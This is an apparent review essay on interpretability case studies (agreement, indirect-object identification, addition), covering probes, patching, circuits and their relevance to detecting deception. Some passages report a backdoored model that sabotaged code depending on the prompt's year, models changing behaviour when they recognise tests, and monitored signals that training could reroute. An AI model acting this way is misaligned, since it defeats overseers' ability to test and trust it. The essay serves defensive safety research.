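# What syntax and arithmetic case studies have contributed to safety-relevant interpretability

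## The argument for studying simple tasks, and what safety needs from interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it, whereas ordinary testing looks only at inputs and outputs. Much of the early mechanistic work on language models dealt with grammar and arithmetic, such as how a network picks the right form of a verb or adds two numbers. Researchers often had larger aims. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how a small model completes one kind of sentence about two people, and presented the result as evidence that the approach could extend to bigger models and more complex tasks. Safety researchers would like to use it to explain deception and hidden goals.

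### Three tasks

In English, a present-tense verb matches its subject in number, which is called subject-verb agreement. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is a useful test because the noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is singular, so a model that simply agreed with the most recent noun would continue with "is". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) used such sentences to test whether LSTMs, a type of network that came before today's language models, learn sentence structure or only patterns in word order. In the scoring method described in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020), the researcher cuts the sentence off before the verb and counts the model right if it scores "are" higher than "is".

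Wang and colleagues studied a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The answer is the name that is not the subject of the last clause, so a short rule solves the task.

The third task is addition, as in 36 + 59 = 95. Researchers have posed it in several forms, from sums written in binary to questions in English.

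### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in them. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations.

Each layer has two main parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. For example, a head at the final "to" of the IOI sentence can copy "Mary" from near the beginning. The second is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which consists of many small units called neurons and processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model in which Wang and colleagues studied IOI, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all. It is tiny by present standards, which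 is one reason researchers could examine every head in turn.

After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's, here "Mary" and "John". Because the conversion is exponential, a logit difference of *d* makes the right token *e^d* times as probable as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 IOI sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, but its average probability was only 49%, since words such as "the" can also follow "gave a drink to". Even on a task this simple, a model's measured performance depends on the metric.

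A researcher can find out what the activations mean by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from them, such as whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends treating a probe's result as a hypothesis to be tested by experiment.

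The experiments interfere with the model while it runs, for example by ablation, which removes a component's contribution. The crudest version sets the component's activation to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method, so they replaced the activation with an average across sentences. Averaging removes what varies between sentences, such as which name a head is copying, and keeps what stays the same, such as the fact that it is copying a name.

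Activation patching is more selective. It usually starts from a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one relevant detail and have different correct answers, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher runs the model on the singular version and saves its activations, then runs it on the plural version with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the output moves from "are" towards "is", that component carried information about grammatical number that the answer depended on. The experiment finds only what differs between the two inputs. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, patching between prompts about the capitals of France and Italy can locate what separates "Paris" from "Rome", but it doesn't explain why the model answers with a city at all.

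Repeated over many components, such experiments can yield a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit's faithfulness is the degree to which it reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task when the researcher ablates everything else. One common definition, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopt for their benchmark of interpretability methods, is

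$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference, *C* the circuit, *N* the whole network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and a value of 1 means that it produces the same logit difference as the full model.

Heads and neurons are not always the best units for such an explanation, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers can instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space and ideally represents one recognisable concept. Researchers can also use directions to steer a model, adding a direction to the activations or subtracting it to change what the model does. They often find the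 direction by collecting pairs of contrasting texts, one showing the wanted behaviour and one the unwanted, and averaging the differences between their activations.

### What safety researchers want to know

Developers mostly judge a model's safety by giving it prompts and reading its answers. These tests are inexpensive and cover a wide range of behaviour. They can reveal a dangerous capability, but they cannot establish that a model lacks one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, also points out that two models can give identical answers through different computations, one of which may fail or become harmful in new circumstances. A model may also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. In one experiment the survey describes, the year mentioned in the prompt determined whether a specially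 trained model sabotaged the code it wrote, and further safety training did not remove this behaviour.

Safety researchers hope to answer three questions by examining a model's internals. Is the model lying, in the sense of stating something that its own activations represent as false? Is it pursuing a goal that it does not disclose? Does it behave well only because it has recognised a test? An honest model and a dangerous one could produce the same text, at least while they are being monitored.

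A model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong, even on a harmless task like addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and then asked how it had reached 95. The model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Its activations showed a different procedure, in which one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. There is no reason to think the model was being deceptive. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that models learn to describe addition from human explanations but learn to add through a separate process.

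Researchers want to use interpretability for more than detection. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring a model for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing its mechanisms and predicting what it will do in situations nobody has tried. Some of this work doesn't require a full explanation of the model. Barez and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic found a steering direction that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated, which let them observe how the model acted without it. Barez and colleagues also call the general assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

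### The testbed argument

Nobody can yet look up the true mechanism of a lie in a large model, so a method that claims to have found one is hard to check. Grammar and arithmetic look like places to do the checking first. The reasoning has four premises:

1. On these tasks researchers know the right answer and can control the inputs.
2. They can therefore check whether a method has found the real mechanism.
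3. Methods that pass deserve more trust, and researchers can drop methods that fail.
4. That trust carries over when researchers apply the methods to deception and hidden goals.

A task that plays this role is a testbed. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, used the word for binary addition and multiplication. They valued the tiny vocabulary and the fact that a small change in the input can change the answer abruptly, so a model cannot solve new problems by smoothly interpolating between ones it has seen. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives similar reasons for choosing IOI. The answer is a single token, which makes it easy to score, the names and places vary in controlled ways, and earlier work on the circuit is available for comparison. GPT-2 small also got about a fifth of the prompts wrong in that study, which allowed a comparison between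 successes and failures.

Control over the inputs matters because ordinary text is often too easy. Linzen and colleagues drew about 1.35 million agreement problems from Wikipedia, and a network that saw only the nouns in each sentence still chose correctly between a singular and plural verb about 95% of the time. A high score on such text is therefore little evidence that a network has learned grammar. The informative sentences have a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, and researchers can select or write as many of them as they need.

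Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they cite several convincing explanations that later proved false. Simple tasks make such errors easier to catch, because researchers can say in advance what a proposed mechanism should do when one name or digit changes. Mueller and colleagues went further and trained a model to perform indirect object identification (IOI) through a circuit they had specified, so that they could count how many of the circuit's connections each interpretability method recovered.

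Researchers can also use such checks to compare methods. Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark because developers had tended to test new methods in their own ways, which left no common measure of progress. They fixed the altered inputs that everyone must use for patching and kept private a set of IOI sentences with names and objects that do not appear in the public data. Sharkey and colleagues draw a parallel with biology, where researchers learned a great deal by studying a few species intensively, such as the fruit fly, and then applied the resulting tools to other organisms.

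### Four things that might transfer

The fourth premise can mean several things, depending on what carries over from one setting to another. A finding might carry over. For example, if one model works out the last digit of a sum separately from its rough size, another model might do so too. A component might also carry over. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was active for 36 + 59, and also when the model predicted the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the sum is only implicit. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

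A method can transfer to new tasks even when findings and components do not. Activation patching requires a pair of inputs and an output to measure, and neither has to involve names or numbers. A researcher could apply it to a model that refuses dangerous requests without expecting any of the IOI heads to play a part. Standards of evidence may transfer most widely, such as the rule that a probe alone does not show that a model uses the information the probe decodes, or that a proposed circuit must reproduce the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Such a standard can be worth keeping even if the method that first met it proves useless elsewhere.

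These possibilities are independent, and people who disagree about the value of simple tasks may have different ones in mind. Evidence that the IOI circuit is peculiar to GPT-2 small would suggest that the finding doesn't transfer, but it wouldn't settle whether patching works on larger models or whether researchers who practised on IOI became harder to fool.

The opposing worry is that simple tasks favour the wrong methods. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a focus on small models, or on selected subtasks in large ones, may encourage methods that do not generalise to the settings that matter for safety. Mueller and colleagues see a related danger in reusing the same tasks, since researchers may tune their methods to them, so they added two tasks with little or no history of mechanistic study. A deeper difficulty is that addition and agreement are easy to check, because each problem has a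 known answer, often a single token, and a researcher can change one detail and leave the rest alone. A lie may take paragraphs, and no one knows how to write two prompts that differ only in whether the model intends to deceive. A model also has nothing to gain by hiding how it adds. If a method succeeds on simple tasks because of these conditions, that success does not show how it will perform without them.

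## Grammatical agreement and the difference between holding information and using it

Much of the evidence that a model can hold information without using it comes from work on grammar. Researchers gathered this evidence over several years, often by finding that a method they trusted also gave positive results when there was nothing to detect.

### Why the nearest noun is not enough

In "The keys to the cabinet are", "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number. Matching the verb to the most recent noun would wrongly give "is". Looking back a fixed number of words to find the subject does not work either, because any number of words can separate a subject from its verb.

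Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM with only 50 units to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. Its error rate was 0.83% overall and 17.6% on sentences with four attractors. A network given only the nouns did well on ordinary text but had an error rate of up to 84% on the four-attractor sentences, so the full network must have used the other words to work out the structure. Networks trained only to predict the next word did much worse. A large Google language model, among the best of its time, got the verb form wrong in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone was not enough to teach agreement. Later language models did learn agreement that way, which raised the question of how they compute it.

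The 2016 study had already briefly examined units inside the network. One unit tracked the subject's number through phrases like "the toys of the boys". In "the toys that the boys", it reset at "that" and tracked the new subject instead. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) traced long-distance agreement in an LSTM to a small circuit centred on three closely interacting units.

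### What a probe can and cannot show

Probes can find information that is spread over many units. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict the verb's number from the activations of an LSTM language model. When the model later chose the right verb, probes on the upper layer's output were right about 90% of the time, averaged over the words of the sentence. When it later chose the wrong verb, they were right only 62% of the time, and their errors often began at the subject. The model's accuracy rose sharply when the researchers used the probes to adjust the activations just after the subject, so in this case the model was using the information that the probes read.

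By contrast, *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), a study of Basque, reports that a network's activations largely contained the information needed for the right word ending even when the network produced a wrong one. But the probes were small neural networks with two hidden layers, which can learn a good deal on their own.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. The main task was part-of-speech tagging, which means giving each word one of 45 labels, such as noun or verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising which label went with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy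 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A probe with one hidden layer, trained on the activations of ELMo, an LSTM-based model from 2018, scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe, which has no hidden layer, scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26. Hewitt and Liang's control thus distinguished two probes with nearly equal accuracy on the real labels. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the first probe's selectivity to about 17 and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. The control also complicated comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but its activations also made the word itself easier to identify, which made labels easier to memorise.

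*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its new prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although a separate test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers helps explain this result. If the activations make a word easy to identify, they also make its random label easy to look up. Low selectivity therefore casts doubt on what a probe's accuracy means, but it does not prove that the activations lack the property.

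The control is now used well beyond grammar. Barez and colleagues include it in their safety survey. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the answer when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in its main analysis did better than their controls. The study applied a standard of evidence from syntax research to a different kind of problem, but it didn't use any of the findings about parts of speech.

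### Removing the information

Selectivity still concerns only whether the information is present. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model needs it, by removing a property from the activations and measuring what happens to the model's predictions. They first trained a linear probe for the property, which gives a direction θ in activation space, and then subtracted from each activation *r* the part that lies along it:

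$$r' = r - \frac{\theta^{\top} r}{\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}}\,\theta$$

A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Removing any directions from the activations might worsen the model's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

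They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in masked words. Beforehand, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were left unmasked in this version of the experiment.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (commonest label) | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after random removal |
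|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

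Elazar and colleagues found that probes could identify phrase boundaries well, but removing that information from the model's representations did not hurt its performance. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties they tested, they found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance to the model, though six properties are too few to rule one out.

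The method has its own weaknesses. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which destroyed nearly everything, and the random control did almost as much harm. The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer, and the researchers suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers. That result also depends on the set-up. When BERT had to predict masked words, as it does in training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, more than the random control did. A finding that the model does not use some information therefore applies only to the layer, kind of encoding and task tested.

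Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, applied the same method to agreement, a task that requires the subject's number. They call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if only the probe does. Probes could read number almost perfectly from both nouns and verbs in BERT. Removing it from the subject in the earlier layers, or from the masked verb in the last few, lowered BERT's accuracy on agreement, so BERT did use it. But BERT encoded number in different directions for nouns and verbs. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers removed the verb directions from the subject or the noun directions from the masked verb. A single probe trained on nouns and verbs together also read number almost perfectly, yet removing its directions at the masked verb had little effect. Even when a model uses a property, a probe can find an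 encoding of it that the model does not use at that point in the sentence.

### Changing one thing at a time

Removing a property from a whole layer does not show which components carry it. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for working out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. The cause here is the number of the subject, and the intermediate step is a single neuron. Let *y* be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. The total effect (TE) of changing the subject from singular to plural, or the reverse, and the indirect effect (NIE) through neuron *z* are

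$$\text{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{swap}}}{y} - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{NIE}(z) = \frac{y_{z}}{y} - 1$$

Here *y*<sub>swap</sub> is the same ratio after the subject changes, and *y<sub>z</sub>* is the ratio when the sentence stays the same but neuron *z* takes its value from the changed sentence. Measuring *y<sub>z</sub>* is activation patching on one neuron.

When the verb directly followed the subject, GPT-2 models of various sizes had total effects between 1,000 and 5,000, which means the correct verb form was roughly 30 to 70 times as probable as the wrong one. Models with random weights had total effects near zero. In GPT-2, the indirect effect of the most important neurons grew towards the last layers when the subject and verb were adjacent. When even one adverb separated them, the effect peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then declined. The team interpreted this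 as two mechanisms, one for adjacent subjects and verbs and one for separated ones.

Transformer-XL, a model with a similar training objective, showed the same split, while XLNet, which learned from many different word orders, showed a single pattern. XLNet's result is hard to interpret because a single mechanism should reuse the same neurons across sentence types, but XLNet's neurons overlapped less than those of the other models. Finlayson and colleagues also failed to get consistent results for attention heads. Their method tests neurons one at a time, so it can miss groups that matter only together.

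By then researchers had many ways to look for a direction that controls a behaviour, but each team had tested its own on different data. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built a common benchmark from 29 grammatical tasks and ran it on Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. Each method proposes one direction *a*, scaled to length 1. The researcher runs the model on one sentence of a minimal pair and replaces only the part of the activation along *a* with its value from the other sentence:

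$$f(b) \;\rightarrow\; f(b) + \big(f(s)\cdot a - f(b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

where *f(b)* is the activation for the original sentence and *f(s)* the activation for its partner. The score is the logarithm of how much this shifts the odds towards the partner's answer. A probe's direction can then earn credit only if it changes what the model does.

On the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, linear probes scored 3.4, meaning that the swap multiplied the odds by about 30. Random directions scored 0.01. Distributed alignment search (DAS) scored highest, at 9.95. DAS searches directly for the direction whose swap most affects the model's output, and Arora and colleagues suspected that this gave it an unfair advantage. They adapted Hewitt and Liang's control by replacing the right answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". No grammatical mechanism leads to those answers, yet DAS could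 often produce them. Subtracting the control score lowered DAS to 2.5, below the linear probe's 3.8. DAS even found effects in an untrained model with random weights. If a search is free to create an effect of its own, finding a direction that changes the output does not show that the model normally uses that direction.

Researchers still argue for such tests, although the methods have changed. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) criticizes an earlier probing study for not testing the effect on behaviour, and uses interventions instead.

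### How an agreement circuit changed during training

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracked subject-verb agreement during the training of one Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and ten with 410 million, which shared a design but started from different random seeds. The sentences came in minimal pairs, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", and a model passed only if it preferred the right verb for both. The researchers used 400 pairs to find components and 192 others to evaluate them.

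Their basic measure is the agreement gap *G*, the average logarithm of the probability of the verb form that fits the original sentence divided by that of the form that fits its partner. A competent model has a positive gap on the original, *G<sup>b</sup>*, and a negative one on the partner, *G<sup>s</sup>*. For any set of components *C*, they define

$$\text{Necessity}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^{b}} \qquad\qquad \text{Sufficiency}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

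To test necessity, researchers replace the components' activations with averages and measure how much of the gap disappears. To test sufficiency, they patch in activations from the partner sentence and measure how far the model moves towards the partner's answer. Both are matters of degree, unlike necessity and sufficiency in logic. Sufficiency also differs from faithfulness because the rest of the model keeps running, so a circuit can steer the answer without being able to produce it alone.

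All the models learned agreement early. At step 512 they still preferred singular verbs whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% and the larger one reached 99%. The models' agreement gaps at the end of training were close to those at step 2,000.

The mechanism kept changing during training. To find the relevant neurons, Yao and colleagues used a quick score that multiplied each neuron's activation by how sensitive the agreement gap was to that activation, then tested the top-ranked neurons by intervention. At step 2,000, the billion-parameter model needed about 555 neurons at the subject's position to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. By step 8,000 it needed 42, and at the end of training 31. Early in training, two attention heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number to the position where the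 model predicts the verb. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and by the end the stronger of the two early heads contributed little. Many of the relevant neurons stayed the same but came to pass their information through the new head. None of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end, and the leading head changed in six of the ten smaller models.

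For the final version of the billion-parameter model, the researchers assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words. The head in layer 13 carries this signal to the end of the phrase, where eight more neurons raise or lower the scores of particular verb forms. Five of those eight reduce the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating them makes that preference stronger.

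The full model has an agreement gap of 3.48, which makes the right verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages cuts the gap to 0.76, so necessity is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%. Patching in the partner sentence's activations changes the gap to −2.29, so sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48), or 83%. The same tests on all the neurons in the layers and positions under study, about 6,000 times as many as in the circuit, give 83% necessity and 88% sufficiency. Leaving the circuit alone and patching the other neurons in that scope with values from sentences of the opposite number barely moves the gap. Within the head, a single direction out of 256, found with DAS, carries nearly all of the head's effect. As a check, changing the other 255 dimensions does almost nothing.

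The circuit also worked on sentences that were not used to find it. Sufficiency was 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, 85% on 36 new pairs of verb forms and at least 78% on three other sentence structures. It failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", where sufficiency fell to 42%. The neurons that read out the answer may work only directly after a noun.

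Yao and colleagues do not present the circuit as the complete mechanism. Another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number, and the circuit leaves out the first layer's MLP, where the number signal may originate. They chose some neurons by hand and pruned the set by trial and error, so another team might have found a different circuit.

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) built circuits for GPT-2 small out of whole attention heads, with much less clear-cut results. For singular names such as "Alice", 12 heads came close to the full model's accuracy, at 65% against 70%. When the task mixed plurals, negation, tense and irregular verbs, 125 of the 144 heads still reached only 80%, against 100% for the full model. For plural subjects alone, the circuit reached 53%, against 88% for the full model. Africa is wary of the poor scores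 because the search added heads one at a time and could miss combinations. The studies differ in model, task and unit of analysis, so they do not contradict each other. Other teams have also built small agreement circuits from SAE features, but it is not yet established that language models in general use a small circuit for agreement.

### Two lessons for safety, and the objections to them

A probe for deception has the same limitation as the probe that read phrase boundaries in BERT. Even if the probe is highly accurate, the model may not use the information that the probe detects.

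A developer who only wants a warning of deception can rely on a correlation without finding a cause, as long as the correlation holds. But a probe may have learned something that accompanied deception in its training examples, such as a topic or a position in the text, but that may not accompany it in new situations. Control tasks can expose some of these shortcuts, though only the ones a researcher thinks to test. Correlation is not enough if the developer wants to remove or steer the behaviour. Lasri and colleagues, for example, could delete an easily readable encoding of grammatical number and leave agreement intact.

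A second objection is that research on agreement often supported the use of probes. Giulianelli and colleagues used them to improve a model's accuracy, Lasri and colleagues found that BERT did rely on number, and probe directions far outperformed random ones in CausalGym. Nobody knows how often a good probe finds information that the model does not use. The evidence is a reason to follow each probe with an intervention, not to abandon probes. That step was easier for number because a model needs number to produce agreement. To run the same test on deception, researchers need a behaviour that depends just as clearly on the model representing its own statement as deceptive.

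Interventions can also mislead. DAS produced effects in an untrained model, and a property that seems unused in the last layer may matter in earlier layers. Negative probe results can mislead too. Giulianelli and colleagues found that their LSTM stored grammatical number differently at the subject than over the following words, so a probe trained at the subject performed poorly a few words later. Similarly, a probe that finds no sign of deception may have been trained on the wrong form of the signal.

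The second lesson, from Yao and colleagues, is that a model's behaviour can stay the same while the mechanism behind it changes. In one of the smaller Pythia models, training became unstable late on. At step 50,000, 12 neurons accounted for half of the agreement effect. By the end of training, 30 neurons accounted for half, and none of the earlier 12 was among them, yet the model could still handle agreement. Similarly, if a developer finds the component that carries a dangerous signal and monitors it, further training might reroute the signal while the model still passes all the same behavioural tests.

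Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, which followed four tasks through the training of Pythia models and found that the algorithm stayed stable while the components changed. Yao and colleagues' own results partly fit this pattern. In the billion-parameter model, 18 of the 21 neurons that mattered at step 18,000 still mattered at the end of training, and the signal always carried the subject's number to the verb. An explanation of the algorithm may therefore stay accurate for longer than a list of components. However, a monitor has to read particular activations, so it would need to be checked again after each round of training.

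The behaviour was also not perfectly stable. The billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 99% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end of training, and its final errors were all in sentences with a noun of the opposite number before the verb. A sufficiently detailed behavioural test might have given a hint that something had changed. Most of the reorganisation also happened in the first half of training, and the study covers ordinary pretraining of small models, not the later training that developers use to shape a model's conduct. No one in this line of work has observed a harmless mechanism becoming harmful while behaviour stayed the same. The agreement results give a reason to test for this and provide the measurements to do so.

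## The indirect object task and the tests a circuit explanation must pass

Yao and colleagues could measure how much of the agreement effect ran through their circuit, but they could not tell whether another team would have found the same one. Indirect object identification (IOI) offers more evidence on that question, because many researchers have re-examined the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call it the most studied circuit in any language model. Wang and colleagues set out three tests for a circuit explanation and reported that their own circuit failed one of them.

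### From the second "John" to the answer

One way to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any that appears twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does something close to this with three main groups of attention heads.

An attention head gives each earlier position a weight that determines how much it copies from that position. It computes each weight by comparing a query from the current position with a key from the earlier one.

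Three duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend mostly to the first "John" and so record that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the final "to". They copy this record from the second "John" and add it to the queries of the name-mover heads, so those heads attend less to "John". The three name-mover heads, also at the final "to", then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

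Four induction heads and two previous-token heads produce the same record in another way. A previous-token head marks "went" as the word that followed "John". When "John" appears again, an induction head finds "went" and so locates the first "John". Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences, but their use here to mark positions was unexpected. Wang and colleagues did not work out how it happens.

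Two heads that lower the right answer's score and eight backup heads bring the total to 26, or 18% of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count each head separately at each position in the sentence, and the circuit uses each head at only one position.

### Working backwards from the output

Ordinary activation patching cannot separate a head that writes the answer directly from one that acts through other heads, because everything after the patched head changes too. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the direct route from a sending head to a chosen receiver:

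1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the IOI sentence again. Give the sending head its output from the altered version, hold every other head at its original output, and record what would reach the receiver.
3. Run the IOI sentence once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and measure the logit difference.

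The researchers began with the final output as the receiver. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply lowered the logit difference, and these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To check that the heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

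Next they took the queries of these name-mover heads as the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. They then took the values of the S-inhibition heads as the receiver and found the duplicate-token and induction heads.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences where one signal stayed the same and the other was random or reversed. The results roughly fit

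$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where *P* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and *T* is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for a reversed one. With both signals intact the formula gives 3.30, against a measured 3.55. With both reversed it gives −3.30, against −3.16. So the heads mostly communicate where the repeated name first appeared, and the name itself matters less.

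### Three tests, and the one the circuit failed

Let *F(C)* be the average logit difference when the researcher ablates every head outside the circuit *C*, and let *M* be the full model. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if *F(C)* is close to *F(M)*. Theirs came to 3.10 against 3.56, which is 87% of the full model's figure. In the normalised form that Mueller and colleagues use, the calculation is

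$$f = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)} = \frac{3.10 - 0}{3.56 - 0} \approx 0.87$$

if the fully ablated model, ∅, has no preference between the names. If it still favoured the right name by 1.00, the score would fall to 2.10/2.56, or 0.82, because the circuit would get no credit for a preference that exists without it.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms, either of which is enough to do the task. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. The omission appears when the researcher removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, because the circuit then fails and the model carries on. Completeness therefore requires that, for every subset *K* of the circuit's components,

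$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small, where the backslash means "without".

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, gave small gaps. But when the researchers built subsets one head at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the test, but the subsets responsible mixed heads from several groups, so the failure did not show what was missing.

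The third test, minimality, checks whether every component is needed. For each head *v*, there must be some set *K* of other heads such that removing *v* along with *K* gives noticeably different performance from removing *K* alone. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low. With the name-mover and opposing heads already removed, removing one of the backup heads changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

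Faithfulness alone is not enough to judge a circuit explanation. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit from 13 of the heads, with no backup or opposing heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so a researcher who measured only faithfulness would have preferred this poorer explanation. Testing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete.

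If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as the explanation claims, repeating both names should cause more errors. To test this prediction, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before John gives Mary something, so that both names appeared twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing about the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes them.

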